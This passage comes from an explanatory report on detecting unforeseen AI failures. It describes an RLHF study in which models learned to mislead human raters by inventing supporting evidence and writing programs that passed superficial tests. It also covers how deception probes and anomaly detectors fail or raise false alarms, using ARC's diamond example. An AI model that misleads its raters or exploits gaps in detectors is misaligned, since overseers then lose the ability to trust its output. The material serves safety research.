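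### Misleading answers that ordinary training produced

The most direct test of the analogy so far involves language models that learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. If raters overlook some mistakes, a model can improve its ratings by making its mistakes harder to spot.

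The researchers applied standard RLHF methods to two models with seven billion parameters, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage, or ten to judge a program. They approved the models' answers 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often after the training than before it, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 points on the passages with one version of the training, and by 18.3 points on the programs. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed the simple tests people usually try.

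Wen and colleagues applied Anthropic's probing method to these models, and it did no better than chance. They conclude that a method's success at detecting planted deception is a poor benchmark for how well it detects unplanted deception.

The result has two plausible explanations. The model may not represent its answer as misleading, since training rewarded whatever pleased the raters, and then there is no trace of deception to find. Or it may represent the answer as misleading in a direction that the probe doesn't read. The result is strong evidence against assuming that a probe will transfer. But the fault in this test affected many answers, rather than appearing rarely under a particular condition. The result is therefore little evidence about how a detector that compares inputs with trusted data would respond to a rare unplanted failure.

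More recent evidence on probes for deception is mixed. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), whose title includes the claim that probes "effectively detect sabotage", earlier researchers found probes at least as good as monitors that read a model's text at several tasks. These include predicting from a model's reasoning whether its answer will be safe, and catching models that lie in response to dangerous requests. But access to a model's internals did not help an AI agent that audited other models for misaligned behaviour. The paper also cites evidence that models represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once, so a probe trained on one form may miss another. *AgentDecept* (2026), which studies software agents that report on their own work, similarly reports that probes' results in earlier tests varied with the setting and type of lie. It trains separate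 probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation, and cites warnings against treating a probe's score as direct access to what a model believes.

Most of these probes learn from labelled examples of deception, so they are best suited to failures that somebody has already thought of. Anomaly detection needs only examples of normal behaviour and could in principle catch a failure nobody foresaw. But it also flags anything else that is new.

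### Unusual but harmless

ARC illustrates this problem with a diamond in a vault. Suppose a model has learned from recordings in which nobody tried to steal the diamond, and it later proposes a defence that stops a robber. The diamond still appears on camera, but for a reason that never occurred in the recordings, so a detector may flag the successful defence just as it would flag a thief tampering with the cameras. ARC considers false alarms caused by changed conditions much more severe than those on familiar inputs.

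In the quirky models, Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the same answer as Alice's correct reasoning, and the detectors picked out Bob's prompts on those questions about as well as on the others. With the adapted SPECTRE method on Llama, the AUROC was 0.806 when the two agreed and 0.766 when they disagreed. The detector was right in the sense that it had found an unusual way of answering, but an alarm on the questions where they agreed would have led someone to investigate a correct answer.

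The science questions show how a harmless change in the data can hide the signal. Over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set, while over 99% were "false" in the test set. Even test questions without Bob therefore differed from the trusted ones, and Johnston and colleagues think this may be why detection failed. Some detectors had AUROCs below 0.4, so they usually ranked normal questions as more anomalous than Bob's.

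A milder version of the same effect appeared on the population questions, where harder questions concerned smaller cities. When EleutherAI plotted the activations from a middle layer of Mistral, the second most important direction separated the easy trusted questions from the normal hard ones. The researchers suggest that this direction may just track city size. Bob's prompts stood out along a different direction, so detection still worked on that task, but a detector could also flag a question about a small town.

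A false alarm may do little harm if it only leads a person to check the output, which ARC suggests might be acceptable for deceptive alignment. Blocking the output instead would stop the clever defence as well as the tampering. When failures are very rare, reviewers will spend most of their time on unusual but harmless outputs.

ARC has sketched a way to tell the two apart using a second sensor. The diamond sits on a pressure plate, so if it is safe, the camera image and the weight on the plate should both look normal because the diamond is there. That is true whether nobody tried to steal the diamond or a clever defence stopped the thief. A thief who tampers with both sensors also produces normal readings, but their agreement no longer comes from the diamond being there. The detector would flag an input if it found an explanation that accounts for each reading separately but not for their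 agreement. ARC has mostly set this idea aside until it has a working definition of an explanation, which the rest of its proposal also needs.
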